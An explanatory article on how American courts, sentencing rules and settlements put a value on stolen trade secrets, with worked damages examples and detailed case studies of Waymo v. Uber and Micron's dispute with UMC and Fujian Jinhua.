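# What trade-secret damages and settlements reveal about the value of stolen technology

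## How courts put a price on a stolen secret

Trade-secret damages are the money a court orders one party to pay another for wrongfully taking, disclosing or using confidential business information. In the United States, the owner of stolen technology can sue under state law, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, or both, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the same theft. Judges and juries then have to put a figure on the secret, as damages, a fine, or an estimate of loss that lengthens a prison sentence. In many disputes, the parties agree on a payment before a court decides.

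Trade-secret awards and settlements are of interest outside the courtroom because secret technology rarely has a published price. They are among the few public revealed valuations of such technology, meaning values inferred from what people paid, accepted or had to pay rather than from what they said it was worth. Model weights, the numbers a trained AI model has learned, are now also hard to value because most of the leading AI companies keep them secret. How well an award or settlement measures a technology's worth depends on what the court or the parties counted, and American law allows them to count several different things.

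### What the law protects

Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as business, scientific, technical or engineering information, in any form, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret when one knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent after getting it improperly or under a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent development. This exception affects the price of a stolen secret because anyone may lawfully redo the work, so a thief's advantage over an honest rival consists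 of the time, money and risk of failure that redoing it would have involved.

State law is much the same. Every state except New York and North Carolina has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model statute amended in 1985, according to the lawyers Ghiam and Fuccile in *Understanding IP Damages, Part 4*. North Carolina has a similar statute of its own, and New York judges apply common-law principles.

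A court can't look up the market price of a trade secret as it can for a stolen car. A secret is valuable partly because few people know it, so every sale puts some of that value at risk, and a buyer who inspects the secret before paying may no longer need to pay. According to the prefatory note to the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (1985), one reason firms choose secrecy over patents is that a patent requires disclosure, and if a court later strikes the patent down, the inventor has informed competitors and received nothing in return. When secrets do change hands, they are usually part of a larger deal, such as the purchase of a company or a licence that includes support and maintenance.

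The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) points out that an owner and a thief can hold a trade secret at the same time. Unlike someone whose car is stolen, the owner of a stolen process still has it, and has lost only some of the benefit of having it exclusively.

### The civil measures

Under federal law, a court can measure compensation for a stolen trade secret in three ways. It may award the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the wrongdoer that the figure for actual loss leaves out. In place of both, it may order the wrongdoer to pay a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensatory sum, for a total of up to three times that sum, and may also award reasonable attorney's fees. Section 3 of the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* has nearly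 the same wording. The *Commentary on Monetary Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation*, from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, describes the rules as "easy to state but often difficult to apply".

Actual loss usually means lost profits. Stout's *Measuring Damages for the Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, a guide from a valuation consultancy, says the calculation should be incremental. The expert takes the revenue from the lost sales and subtracts only what it would have cost to make those units. Rent and administrative salaries may not change with the number of units sold, so the owner's average profit margin can be misleading. A second method compares the value of the whole business before and after the theft, and requires proof that the secret's loss caused the difference.

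Unjust enrichment measures what the wrongdoer gained from the theft. Ghiam and Fuccile list the wrongdoer's profits, higher productivity, added market share and saved development costs. Appeals courts disagree about saved development costs, which were the deciding issue in the TriZetto and Tata cases. An owner may recover both its own loss and the wrongdoer's gain, but may not count the same dollar twice.

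A reasonable royalty is the licence fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed in a hypothetical negotiation, normally set at the time the misappropriation began. Experts start with real licences for similar technology, where any exist, and adjust them. As Stout notes, federal courts often borrow fifteen factors from a patent case, *Georgia-Pacific*, for this purpose. The Senate committee that reported on the 2016 Act wrote that it did not intend to encourage royalties and preferred remedies that first stop the use of the secret. This preference is understandable because a thief who pays only a royalty pays what an honest licensee would have paid, and so risks little by taking the secret without permission.

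### One theft, several sums

Suppose a manufacturer of industrial filters has spent $80m over five years, including dead ends, on a process for making a better membrane. An engineer takes the process to a rival. The rival could have developed the same membrane itself for $50m in three years, but with the stolen process it starts selling at once. Over the next three years it sells 200,000 filters at $1,000 each, making a profit of $300 on each. Half of that profit comes from the membrane and half from the rival's casing, brand and service network. Without the membrane, the rival would have lost 50,000 of those sales to the owner, which would have made an incremental profit of $400 on each.

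The owner's actual loss is then 50,000 times $400, or $20m. The rival's profit is $60m, of which $30m is due to the membrane. The court can combine loss and gain without double counting by awarding the $20m plus the rival's membrane profit on only the other 150,000 filters, which at $150 each comes to $22.5m. A royalty would be based on a hypothetical negotiation between the two firms for a three-year licence. The owner would accept no less than the $20m it stood to lose, and the rival would pay no more than the $30m the membrane would bring in, so a court might settle on $25m.

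| Measure | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 50,000 × $400 | $20m |
| Reasonable royalty | between $20m and $30m | $25m |
| Rival's profit due to the secret | 200,000 × $300 × ½ | $30m |
| Actual loss plus profit not already counted | $20m + $22.5m | $42.5m |
| Avoided development cost | what the rival would have spent | $50m |
| Rival's whole profit on the filters | 200,000 × $300 | $60m |
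| Avoided cost plus maximum exemplary damages | $50m + $100m | $150m |

Every row uses the same undisputed facts, yet the highest figure is more than seven times the lowest. In a real case the parties also dispute the facts, each with its own expert, so a headline award is hard to interpret without knowing which row it came from.

### Head starts and apportionment

How large each of these figures may grow depends partly on the head start, which is the time a wrongdoer saved by not developing the secret or lawfully working it out for itself. Ghiam and Fuccile explain that damages run for as long as the information remains a protected secret, plus any further period in which the wrongdoer keeps an advantage over honest competitors. Injunctions have a similar limit. Under the uniform act, as Hanna and Simmons describe it, an order forbidding use may last as long as the secret exists and then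 until the head start has expired. In exceptional circumstances, a court may let the use continue if the wrongdoer pays a royalty.

In the filter example the head start is three years. If the rival convinces a jury that it would have needed only one year, and its sales were even over the period, the $30m of membrane profit falls to $10m. In a case cited by the law firm Proskauer, Comet Technologies won unjust-enrichment damages on the theory that its competitor XP had gained a head start in developing equipment for making semiconductor chips. But the length of a head start is a guess about a project that never took place, and *Disputed Issues in Awarding Unjust Enrichment Damages in Trade Secret Cases* lists the proper duration of such damages among five unsettled legal questions. Another is whether an owner can claim the entire market value of the defendant's company.

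The relation between damages and injunctions is also unsettled. *Questions Surrounding Awards of Monetary Relief for Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2026), a post on a blog about patent remedies, notes the recent run of nine- and ten-figure awards and asks how awards for avoided costs should fit with injunctions that cancel a head start. In the filter example, suppose the owner discovers the theft before the rival has sold anything. A three-year ban plus a payment of $50m would put the rival where lawful development would have left it, but the same payment with a permanent ban would make the rival pay the full cost of a process it could never use.

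Apportionment means separating the part of a profit or loss that is due to the secret from the part due to everything else. In the example, it accounts for the difference between $60m and $30m. Stout reads the case law as generally requiring the owner to prove only the defendant's sales, after which the defendant must show which profits had other causes. A defendant with poor records may therefore have to give up profits that came from its own brand and service network. *Disputed Issues* treats this shift in the burden of proof as another open question.

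An owner that sues over several secrets but proves only some of them also faces an apportionment problem. Joyce and Porto (2024) point to *Proofpoint v. Vade Secure*, in which a federal court in California set aside a jury's unjust-enrichment award in 2023. They advise owners to build damages models that can be narrowed to the secrets proved at trial.

A dispute between Ford and its software supplier Versata involved both difficulties. Ford had licensed Versata's programs for working out which vehicle parts fit together. In 2014, after talks over a new licence failed, Ford released its own program. In 2022 a jury found that Ford had misappropriated three of the four secrets in the case and awarded $22.4m for them. The trial judge reduced the award to $0 because the jury had no reliable way to determine how long Ford would have needed to develop those three. The judge had earlier excluded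 Versata's damages expert, in part for failing to apportion, and had limited Versata to a royalty based on past licence fees because anything more would be "a huge and undeserved windfall".

In May 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that both the federal and the Michigan statute entitle an owner to seek unjust enrichment, and it ordered a new trial on the trade-secret damages (*Versata Software, LLC v. Ford Motor Company*, FindLaw). It also restored a separate award of $82.3m for breach of contract, which the trial judge had cut to $3. That award was close to the basic licence fee of $10.95m a year over seven and a half years. The secret therefore had a price history, which is rare, but that history did not determine the trade-secret damages. As the law professor Crouch (2026) puts it in *The Unjust Enrichment Option*, an owner's willingness to license does not limit it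 to a royalty. The court quoted with approval an earlier ruling that a party that misappropriates a secret it could have licensed must bear the risk of paying more.

### Value in criminal cases

Criminal courts need a value for other purposes, including sentencing, and can choose from other measures of it. Federal judges consult the Sentencing Guidelines, which use the facts of a crime to calculate an offence level, a score that helps set the recommended prison term. Section 2B1.1, the guideline for theft and fraud, adds levels according to the loss amount. The table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, has sixteen bands, ranging from no added levels for a loss of $9,000 or less to 30 for a loss above $750m. The revision raised the thresholds to reflect inflation since 2014 but kept the same number of bands.

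Under the federal sentencing guideline, loss means the greater of actual loss and intended loss. This rule was in the guideline's commentary for years. After a federal appeals court refused to follow it, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827* moved it into the guideline itself in November 2024. Intended loss is the monetary harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", even if the harm was unlikely or impossible. Courts can use the defendant's gain instead only when there is a loss but they cannot reasonably determine it.

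A judge need only make a reasonable estimate. For trade secrets, the commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) suggests using either the cost of developing the information or the reduction in its value caused by the offence. In the filter example, the development cost of $80m would add 22 levels, while a reduction in value of $20m would add 20. The bands are so wide that this fourfold difference in valuation changes the score by only two levels, and differences above $750m don't change it at all. A sentencing figure may therefore be precise enough for sentencing but too rough to show what the secret is worth.

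How a court defines loss can matter far more than the arithmetic. In *United States v. Xue*, a prosecution over secrets of the drug company GSK, the government's economist put the intended loss at more than $1 billion and the defence put it at $0. According to the appeal opinion on FindLaw, the court found $0 because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants purposely sought to inflict a loss on GSK. GSK's research might still have been worth a great deal, because the finding concerned the defendants' purpose. *United States v. Ding*, over Google's AI infrastructure secrets, raises similar difficulties.

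A court must order a convicted defendant to repay the victim for specified losses, so restitution can be small even when the stolen technology is valuable. Fines on companies can instead reflect the secret's value to the thief. In the text of the federal chapter published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the maximum fine for a company that steals a trade secret is $5m or three times the secret's value "to the organization", whichever is greater. The $5m figure rises to $10m if the theft benefits a foreign government. Congress expressly included in the secret's value to the company the research, design and other reproduction costs that it avoided, so the dispute over avoided costs in civil suits does not arise here. On avoided cost alone, the rival in the filter example could face a fine of up to $150m.

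### Five things that "value" can mean

Behind these rules lie five quantities, which lawyers and journalists often call by the one name.

- Value to the owner is what the owner expects to earn from having the secret while its rivals do not.
- Value to the thief is what the thief can earn or save with it.
- Cost to recreate is what a competent firm would have to spend to arrive at the same result lawfully.
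- The price in a willing sale is what an owner and a buyer would agree if neither had to deal.
- The sum that ends a lawsuit is what a defendant pays, and a plaintiff accepts, to avoid a judgment.

A secret's value to its owner can differ widely from the owner's loss when it is stolen. Suppose the filter maker expected the membrane to earn it $200m over the years. The theft cost it $20m, because only one rival obtained the process. Had the rival published the process, the loss might have approached the full $200m. Actual loss therefore measures how much the secret's value to its owner fell, which depends on what the thief did. The secret's value to the thief depends just as much on who the thief is. A firm without a factory or customers could have earned very little from the membrane in three years.

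The owner's development cost has an uncertain relation to all of these. Stout regards it as generally a floor for damages, since it recovers the investment. But it is a floor on the secret's worth only if the owner would make the same investment again. Firms spend large sums on processes that rivals soon surpass, and sometimes find a valuable one cheaply. The owner's past spending can also differ from the cost of recreating the secret ($80m versus $50m in the example), because a second developer may avoid the first one's mistakes.

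Courts do not always separate the different kinds of value a secret can have. According to an article in the National Law Review, a calculation of unjust enrichment under the federal act may take into account factors such as the plaintiff's lost profits, the defendant's actual profits and the price a reasonably prudent investor would have paid for the secret.

### What a settlement figure contains

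Settlements need separate treatment because neither side has to prove the amount. A simple model from the economics of litigation shows what goes into it. Let D be the award a court would make if it found the defendant liable, p the probability of that finding, and c the legal costs each side would still have to pay if the case continued. A plaintiff who goes on to judgment can expect to receive p × D − c after costs, so it should accept no less than that to settle. The defendant can expect to pay p × D + c, including its own costs, so it should pay no more than that. Any settlement between these amounts leaves both sides better off than they could expect to be at trial.

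If a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning an expected award of $1,000m, and each side has $20m in costs remaining, the plaintiff would accept no less than $280m ($300m less $20m) and the defendant would pay no more than $320m. A settlement of $300m would be unremarkable, although it is less than a third of the award expected if the plaintiff won.

The two sides may disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning. If the plaintiff puts it at 40% and the defendant at 20%, the plaintiff will accept no less than $380m and the defendant will pay no more than $220m, so no payment is acceptable to both. In general, they can settle only if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the damages D, is no larger than their combined costs. Here those costs are $40m, so the estimates can differ by at most four percentage points. Large claims can therefore go to trial over small disagreements about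 the odds, and the cases that settle are not a random sample of thefts.

If a finding of liability would also bring an injunction that cost the defendant $500m in closed factories and cancelled contracts, the defendant's expected cost of continuing the case becomes 30% of $1,500m, plus $20m. The most it would pay to settle therefore rises to $470m. The least the plaintiff would accept stays at $280m if the injunction would earn it nothing. The settlement between those two figures depends on bargaining. The $150m increase in the defendant's maximum reflects the cost of stopping a business, which may be far out of proportion to the cost or merit of the secret.

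Inferring a technology's value from a settlement is harder still, because the payment depends first on what the two sides believed a court would do. Leaving injunctions aside, a payment of $300m is equally consistent with a 30% chance of a $1,000m award, a 10% chance of $3,000m or a 75% chance of $400m. Even someone who knew what award the two sides had in mind would have to ask whether it stood for lost profits, avoided costs or a royalty, and whether exemplary damages had tripled it.

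## Waymo v. Uber: self-driving car secrets

*Waymo v. Uber* was a lawsuit over laser sensors for self-driving cars. It ended in February 2018, when Uber gave a 0.34% stake in itself to Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. One engineer's move from Google to Uber led to the purchase of a start-up, a civil trial, an arbitration, a criminal conviction and a bankruptcy. Each produced a different valuation of what had happened, from under $1m to $2.6bn.

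### From the download to the trial

Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer on Project Chauffeur, the Google programme that became Waymo in December 2016. According to the *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2020), he began talking to Uber around May 2015. On 11 December 2015 he downloaded more than 14,000 files from a Google server, including schematics for lidar, the laser sensor a self-driving car uses to measure its distance from surrounding objects. Three days later he copied the files to his own laptop, and on 20 December he met Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, to discuss selling Uber a company he had yet to launch. He took several more files in January 2016 and resigned without notice on 27 January. In February, Uber and the new company, Ottomotto (usually called Otto), signed draft terms that tied incentive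 payments to progress on lidar.

Uber bought Otto in August 2016, and Waymo sued in February 2017. That May, Judge William Alsup ruled that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had taken files that might contain trade secrets. Reuters' *Alphabet's Waymo Takes the Lead Against Uber in Federal Court* (2017) reported that Alsup ordered Uber to return the files but let its self-driving programme continue. Uber fired Levandowski the same month for not cooperating with its own investigation. The trial opened in San Francisco on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled on 9 February, just before the fifth day began, without a jury verdict.

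### How Waymo's expert reached $1.86bn

In September 2017 a lawyer for Uber told the court that Waymo wanted about $2.6bn for a single trade secret, according to Reuters' *Waymo Wants Uber to Pay $2.6 Billion Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2017). Waymo called this false. In a reply quoted in International Business Times' *Waymo disagrees with Uber, says it 'only' seeks $1.86bn*, it said it was asking for $1.859bn for that secret, number 25 on its list, and less for each of the others. The amounts were not cumulative, so $1.859bn was also the most Waymo would seek if the jury found that Uber had taken all the secrets.

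Both figures can be traced to one slide, which Alsup discussed in *Order Excluding Michael Wagner, Restricting Use of Financial Evidence at Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Before Uber bought Otto, Nina Qi, an Uber executive, thought the deal could speed up the company's self-driving programme by one to two years, and she calculated the present value of the extra profits. If Uber's service covered 13 cities by 2022, saving one year was worth $836m and saving two was worth $1.69bn. If it covered 30 cities, the figures were $1.585bn and $2.61bn.

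Michael Wagner, Waymo's damages expert, multiplied Qi's values by the time each secret had supposedly saved. For number 25 he relied on Lambertus Hesselink, another Waymo expert, who believed that this secret alone had saved Uber two years. Wagner put Uber's unjust enrichment at $1.69bn on the cautious assumption and $2.61bn on the optimistic one. To get a reasonable royalty, he started from the enrichment, went through the fifteen *Georgia-Pacific* factors and added 10%, which brings the cautious figure to $1.859bn.

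Wagner's royalty is the odder of the two numbers because it exceeds the entire profit he based it on. By his figures, Uber would have been better off refusing such a licence.

Wagner also valued the same secret at $480m in avoided development costs, far less than the $1.859bn he calculated as a royalty. Both figures assumed that the secret saved two years of development, and Uber had forecast in another internal document that each month saved would spare it $20m. For one other secret, number 90, Wagner proposed only $8m, the cash that Uber had paid for Tyto, a small company that, according to Waymo, had used the secret and secretly belonged to Levandowski.

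### What the judge ruled

On 2 November 2017 Alsup barred Wagner from testifying. A central objection was that Wagner had not apportioned the gain. Qi had valued the whole purchase, which would bring Uber a team of scarce engineers and a chance to slow its competitors, but Wagner credited the entire gain to individual secrets. On his figures, eight secrets together would have saved Uber nearly four years and, on the optimistic assumption, more than $5.5bn. Qi had expected at most two years and $2.61bn from the entire deal.

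Wagner answered that the savings overlapped because engineers could work on different parts of a lidar at the same time. Alsup pointed out that this undermined the rest of the calculation. If the work could proceed in parallel, a delay to one part need not have delayed the whole programme. Uber had made a similar point when it estimated how long it would take to redesign the disputed features, adding that the redesigns would not materially affect its timetable. Wagner used those estimates for six of the secrets but rejected the caveat. He also had not explained how he got from the fifteen factors to the extra 10%.

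Even so, a huge award remained possible. Alsup said that the jury could see Qi's slide and the $20m figure, and that Waymo's lawyers could do the "grade-school arithmetic" themselves. But Waymo would have no expert to vouch for the result. It also needed the judge's permission before telling jurors about its own lost profits or its spending on the secrets, which it put at between $50m and $1bn each.

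Alsup later narrowed the case again. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Jury Instruction on Damages Based Only on Acquisition*, he barred jurors from awarding damages merely because Uber had acquired secrets. Levandowski's download, the best-documented event in the case, would not have been enough on its own for Waymo to win damages.

Uber's own damages expert, Bratic (2017), in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic*, faulted Wagner for not treating the cost of independent development as a cap on the royalty. The logic is that a company able to do the work itself has little reason to pay more than the work would cost. At $20m a month, two years' work would cap the royalty at $480m. But this leaves out the value of time, since a company in a race might well pay more than the cost of development to have the result two years sooner.

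### From $1bn to 0.34%

Waymo's first reported settlement demand was for at least $1bn, a public apology and an independent monitor, and Uber refused, according to The Irish Times' *Alphabet's driver-less car unit demands $1bn from Uber*. Bloomberg's *Inside the Abrupt End of Silicon Valley's Biggest Trial* (2018) dates that demand to October 2017 and reports that on Tuesday, the second day of the trial, Waymo offered to settle for $500m in Uber stock and an outside review of Uber's self-driving software. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, thought this was a good deal and took it to the board, but the board, which still included Kalanick, rejected it. Kalanick testified the next day, and two jurors said afterwards that he had impressed them. On Thursday night, Waymo accepted about half of what it had asked for on Tuesday.

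Waymo received the 0.34% stake, the independent review and a promise that Uber would not use Waymo's confidential information. The promise covered both software and hardware, although the lawsuit had focused on hardware (Fortune, 2018).

Waymo's price thus fell by about three-quarters in four months. The technology stayed the same, but Waymo's legal position weakened. It had lost its damages expert and one of the ways it could have won an award, and the law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg that the company was struggling at trial to establish the key elements of its case.

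### What the shares were worth

Uber settled in shares rather than cash, and because the company was private, the settlement's value depends on which valuation of Uber is used. Investors in Uber's latest funding round had valued it at $72bn, which made the stake worth $245m. Most accounts of the case use this figure, which is 13% of the $1.859bn claim.

Three weeks before the settlement, however, a group led by the Japanese company SoftBank bought a large block of existing Uber shares at a valuation of only $48bn, as Reuters' *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes* (2018) reported. At that price Waymo's stake was worth $163m, or 9% of the claim. The same group also put $1.25bn of new money into Uber at a valuation of $68bn. Employees and early investors accepted the lower price because they had few chances to sell. That price is the better guide to the stake's value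 if Waymo wanted cash quickly, but the higher one may be better if Waymo could wait for Uber to go public.

Uber listed in May 2019 at $45 a share, according to its prospectus (Uber 2019). IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* gives the number of Uber shares at the time of the settlement as about 1.5 billion. If that is right, Waymo received about 5.1 million shares, worth some $230m at the listing price. Six months after the listing, the shares had lost about 40%, which would have left the stake worth around $138m.

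Paying in shares also changes what a settlement costs. The Register's *Uber and its 245 million reasons to settle with Google's Waymo* (2018) suggested that Uber probably could not afford cash. If Uber issued new shares to pay Waymo, the cost fell on all its existing shareholders, including Alphabet, which already owned about 4% of Uber and so bore about $10m of the $245m itself. The settlement also removed a threat to Uber's business, which may well have raised the value of the shares Waymo was getting.

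### Why 13% is not a probability

Under the settlement formula, the ratio of payment to claim equals Waymo's chance of winning only if both sides expected a win to bring an award equal to the claim. The table shows how the implied chance changes with other expected awards, leaving aside legal costs and non-monetary terms.

| Award expected if Waymo won | Chance implied by $245m | Chance implied by $163m |
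|---|---|---|
| $480m (two years of avoided development cost) | 51% | 34% |
| $836m (one year saved, 13 cities) | 29% | 20% |
| $1,859m (Waymo's claim) | 13% | 9% |
| $2,610m (two years saved, 30 cities) | 9% | 6% |
| $5,577m (the claim, tripled by exemplary damages) | 4% | 3% |

The settlement is therefore consistent with an even chance of winning and with a chance of one in thirty. There is little reason to prefer the 13% row, because after November 2017 no expert could tell the jury that $1.859bn was the right number. Bloomberg reported that Alphabet cared more about keeping its technology out of Uber's cars than about the payment. If so, it probably accepted less money in exchange for the non-monetary terms, the review and the promise, and all the percentages in the table are too low.

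### What Uber agreed to pay for Otto

The price of Otto is another possible measure of the value of Waymo's secrets, since Waymo argued that Uber was really buying them. Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016) reported a price of 1% of Uber's stock, or about $680m, for a company less than a year old with no product on the market. The true terms came out during the lawsuit. IEEE Spectrum found that Uber had agreed to issue about 12 million shares, worth about $566m at its 2016 valuation, only if Otto's staff met certain milestones. Levandowski's 5.31 million shares had not vested when Uber fired him. The remaining shares were worth about $221m at the price SoftBank was then offering.

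Uber maintained that it had bought "talent, not technology". Whichever side was right, the price Uber agreed to pay is a useful check on Waymo's damages claim. Waymo wanted more than three times that amount for one secret, while the price covered the whole company, including its engineers and any files they had brought with them. But the price may understate what the technology was worth, because buyers try to pay less than a thing is worth to them, and someone selling stolen designs can't charge what their owner would.

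### The arbitration over Levandowski's pay

Google also began arbitration against Levandowski and Otto's co-founder Lior Ron in October 2016, before Waymo sued Uber. The panel awarded Google $127m for breach of contract and unfair competition, according to the Daily Journal's *Google LLC v. Levandowski et al* (2020). Ron settled for $9.7m. In March 2020 a California court confirmed the award against Levandowski, which interest and legal fees had increased to $179m, and he filed for bankruptcy.

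The $179 million that Levandowski was ordered to pay Google mostly reflects what Google had paid him, not the value of the files he took. Engadget's *Ex-Waymo engineer Levandowski ordered to pay Google $179 million* (2020) quotes a statement from his lawyer, who said that the arbitration "was not about trade secrets" and that Google had fought to take back all of his pay. The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022) puts the amount Google clawed back at $120m.

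Hiring Levandowski cost Uber more than the $245m of stock, because it had agreed to cover claims arising from his move. In 2022 it settled by promising Google a "substantial portion" of the $120m. It also paid Levandowski $2m, and his bankruptcy estate was to pay Google up to $30m, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Approved to Shop Bankruptcy Plan for Votes* (2022) reported.

### The criminal case

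In August 2019 a federal grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, one for each of 33 files. He pleaded guilty to one count in March 2020. Alsup, who also presided over Waymo v. Uber, sentenced him that August and called his offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Levandowski received 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and an order to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. President Trump later pardoned him.

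The fine and the restitution together come to less than 0.05% of what Waymo had claimed for secret 25. But the fine was a punishment, and the restitution repaid Waymo and Google for what they had spent helping the government's investigation, so neither was a valuation of any technology.

The loss amount is also an imperfect guide, because it was negotiated as part of a plea deal. Prosecutors and the defence agreed that it was more than $550,000 and no more than $1.5m, which added 14 levels to the offence score. A loss of $1.859bn would have added 30. The guilty plea covered a 61-page spreadsheet in which the Chauffeur team tracked its quarterly goals and the technical problems it had met and solved, rather than a lidar design. Both sides agreed on this one file and a modest figure to avoid a trial in which the government would have had to prove that each of the 33 files was a trade secret.

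### Secrets or risk

On the day of the settlement, Khosrowshahi (2018) expressed regret in *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* over how Uber had handled the purchase of Otto. He also wrote that Uber did not believe it had received any trade secrets from Waymo or used any of Waymo's proprietary information. If he was right, the $245m bought Uber only an end to the lawsuit.

Uber had good reasons to settle. It planned to list its shares the following year, and Khosrowshahi wanted the case resolved before then. Carrier Management (2018) described the suit as the most pressing legal battle of a company that also faced several federal criminal investigations. Morris (2018), in *Uber’s Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO*, reported that industry watchers saw the deal as close to the best outcome Uber could have hoped for. Alphabet also had a reason to settle, because its publicity-shy chief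 executive, Larry Page, would have had to testify if the trial had continued. The prospect of embarrassment therefore raised the most Uber would pay and lowered the least Alphabet would accept, and nobody outside the talks can tell which effect was larger.

Alsup's remarks at the sentencing lend Uber's denial some support. He said it was "probably true" that Uber's design was going to differ from Waymo's and that much of the material had turned out to be "not too relevant", Courthouse News reported. But when the defence argued that the government had no evidence of Otto or Uber using the secrets, he called the argument a stretch. He thought the files were still useful, as a rival team's game plan would be to a football coach. That kind of value is hard to express as months saved or profits earned.

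The best evidence against Khosrowshahi's denial came from the independent review that Waymo had insisted on. In November 2019, Uber disclosed that it would probably have to license technology from Waymo or make costly changes to its self-driving software. Dave (2019), in *Uber faces costly choices after expert finds it uses Waymo self-driving tech*, reported that the reviewer had found Waymo technology still in use in that software. So the denial was too confident about software, though the finding does not settle whether Uber had used the lidar secrets at issue in the trial.

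On balance, the payment looks much more like the price of ending a lawsuit than the price of the secrets. Waymo halved its demand within three days of the trial, and neither company can have learned much in that time about what a lidar design was worth. The payment also did not give Uber any right to use Waymo's technology. To keep what the reviewer had found in its software, Uber would have to negotiate and pay for a separate licence.

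## Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua: memory-chip secrets

Micron Technology, an American chipmaker, spent six years in litigation over designs for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main working memory of computers. Its opponents were United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and UMC's customer Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company founded to make DRAM domestically. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving one stolen Micron secret, and a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

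The sums that prosecutors, courts and companies attached to these secrets range from about $0.7m to $8.75bn. One is the amount Jinhua agreed to pay UMC for a DRAM manufacturing process before anyone had sued or searched an office. Most trade-secret disputes have no comparable figure.

### From Micron's Taiwan unit to UMC

Only a few manufacturers in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan knew how to make advanced DRAM, and Micron supplied 20–25% of the world's output, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). The Chinese government had made DRAM a national priority, and state bodies set up Jinhua in February 2016 with $5.65bn. UMC made logic chips to its customers' designs and had no advanced DRAM technology of its own.

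In September 2015 UMC hired Stephen Chen, who had just stepped down as president of Micron's Taiwan subsidiary. Chen helped negotiate the agreement with Jinhua and recruited two Micron engineers, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang. Prosecutors alleged that Ho took secret files when he left Micron in October 2015, and that Wang, who was still there, then sent him more. Wang downloaded over 900 files before resigning in April 2016. He told Micron he was joining his family's business, but started at UMC immediately.

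Prosecutors picked out eight secrets from this material. Three were "travelers", documents of 233 to 360 pages that set out every step in making a chip, for three successive generations of Micron's DRAM. Secret 5 was a spreadsheet of design rules, which fix the distances between the parts of a chip so that they don't interfere with one another. Two more spreadsheets held the settings for implantation, a step that gives each type of transistor its electrical properties. Another document explained why Micron had changed its process from one generation to the next. Secret 1 was the combination of everything taken.

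UMC later admitted part of this story, and the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* lists the agreed facts. Ho and Wang brought confidential Micron information to UMC, whose IT department found some of it on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that staff could keep consulting the files undetected. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules. When the Taiwanese authorities searched UMC in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers and devices. Chen became president of Jinhua the same month.

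Whether any secrets reached Jinhua is disputed. Prosecutors alleged that Chen said at a recruiting event in California in October 2016 that UMC had already transferred its DRAM technology. In a statement on its plea, UMC (2020) said it transferred the first-generation process in September 2018. It also said that it had made significant efforts to remove unauthorised information from the process and that it never passed Micron's secrets to Jinhua.

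### A range from $400m to $8.75bn

In its indictment, the US Department of Justice estimated that the secrets were worth "at least $400 million and up to $8.75 billion" to UMC and Jinhua, including the research and other reproduction costs that the two companies had avoided. The top of this range is about 22 times the bottom, and prosecutors gave no calculation for either. The lower figure probably came from Jinhua's contract with UMC, because it equals what Jinhua had agreed to pay UMC for developing the technology. The upper figure has no obvious source. Elsewhere in the indictment, prosecutors wrote that the defendants had hoped to avoid spending "many millions of dollars".

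The top valuation, $8.75bn, is about one and a half times the state funding for the whole of Jinhua, including its factory. Attorney General Jeff Sessions valued the world's supply of DRAM at nearly $50bn when he announced the charges in the US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018). Micron's share of that would be $10bn to $12.5bn, so the top valuation is 70% to 88% of Micron's share. That valuation is possible, since a process can earn profits for years and Jinhua hoped to supply a very large market. But it depends on assumptions about future sales and margins, and prosecutors published none.

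They did not apportion the value among the secrets either. The range applied to secrets 1 to 8 "and each of them". Read literally, that wording means a single spreadsheet of implantation settings was worth at least $400m, the same minimum as the entire collection. Waymo's damages expert had made a similar mistake.

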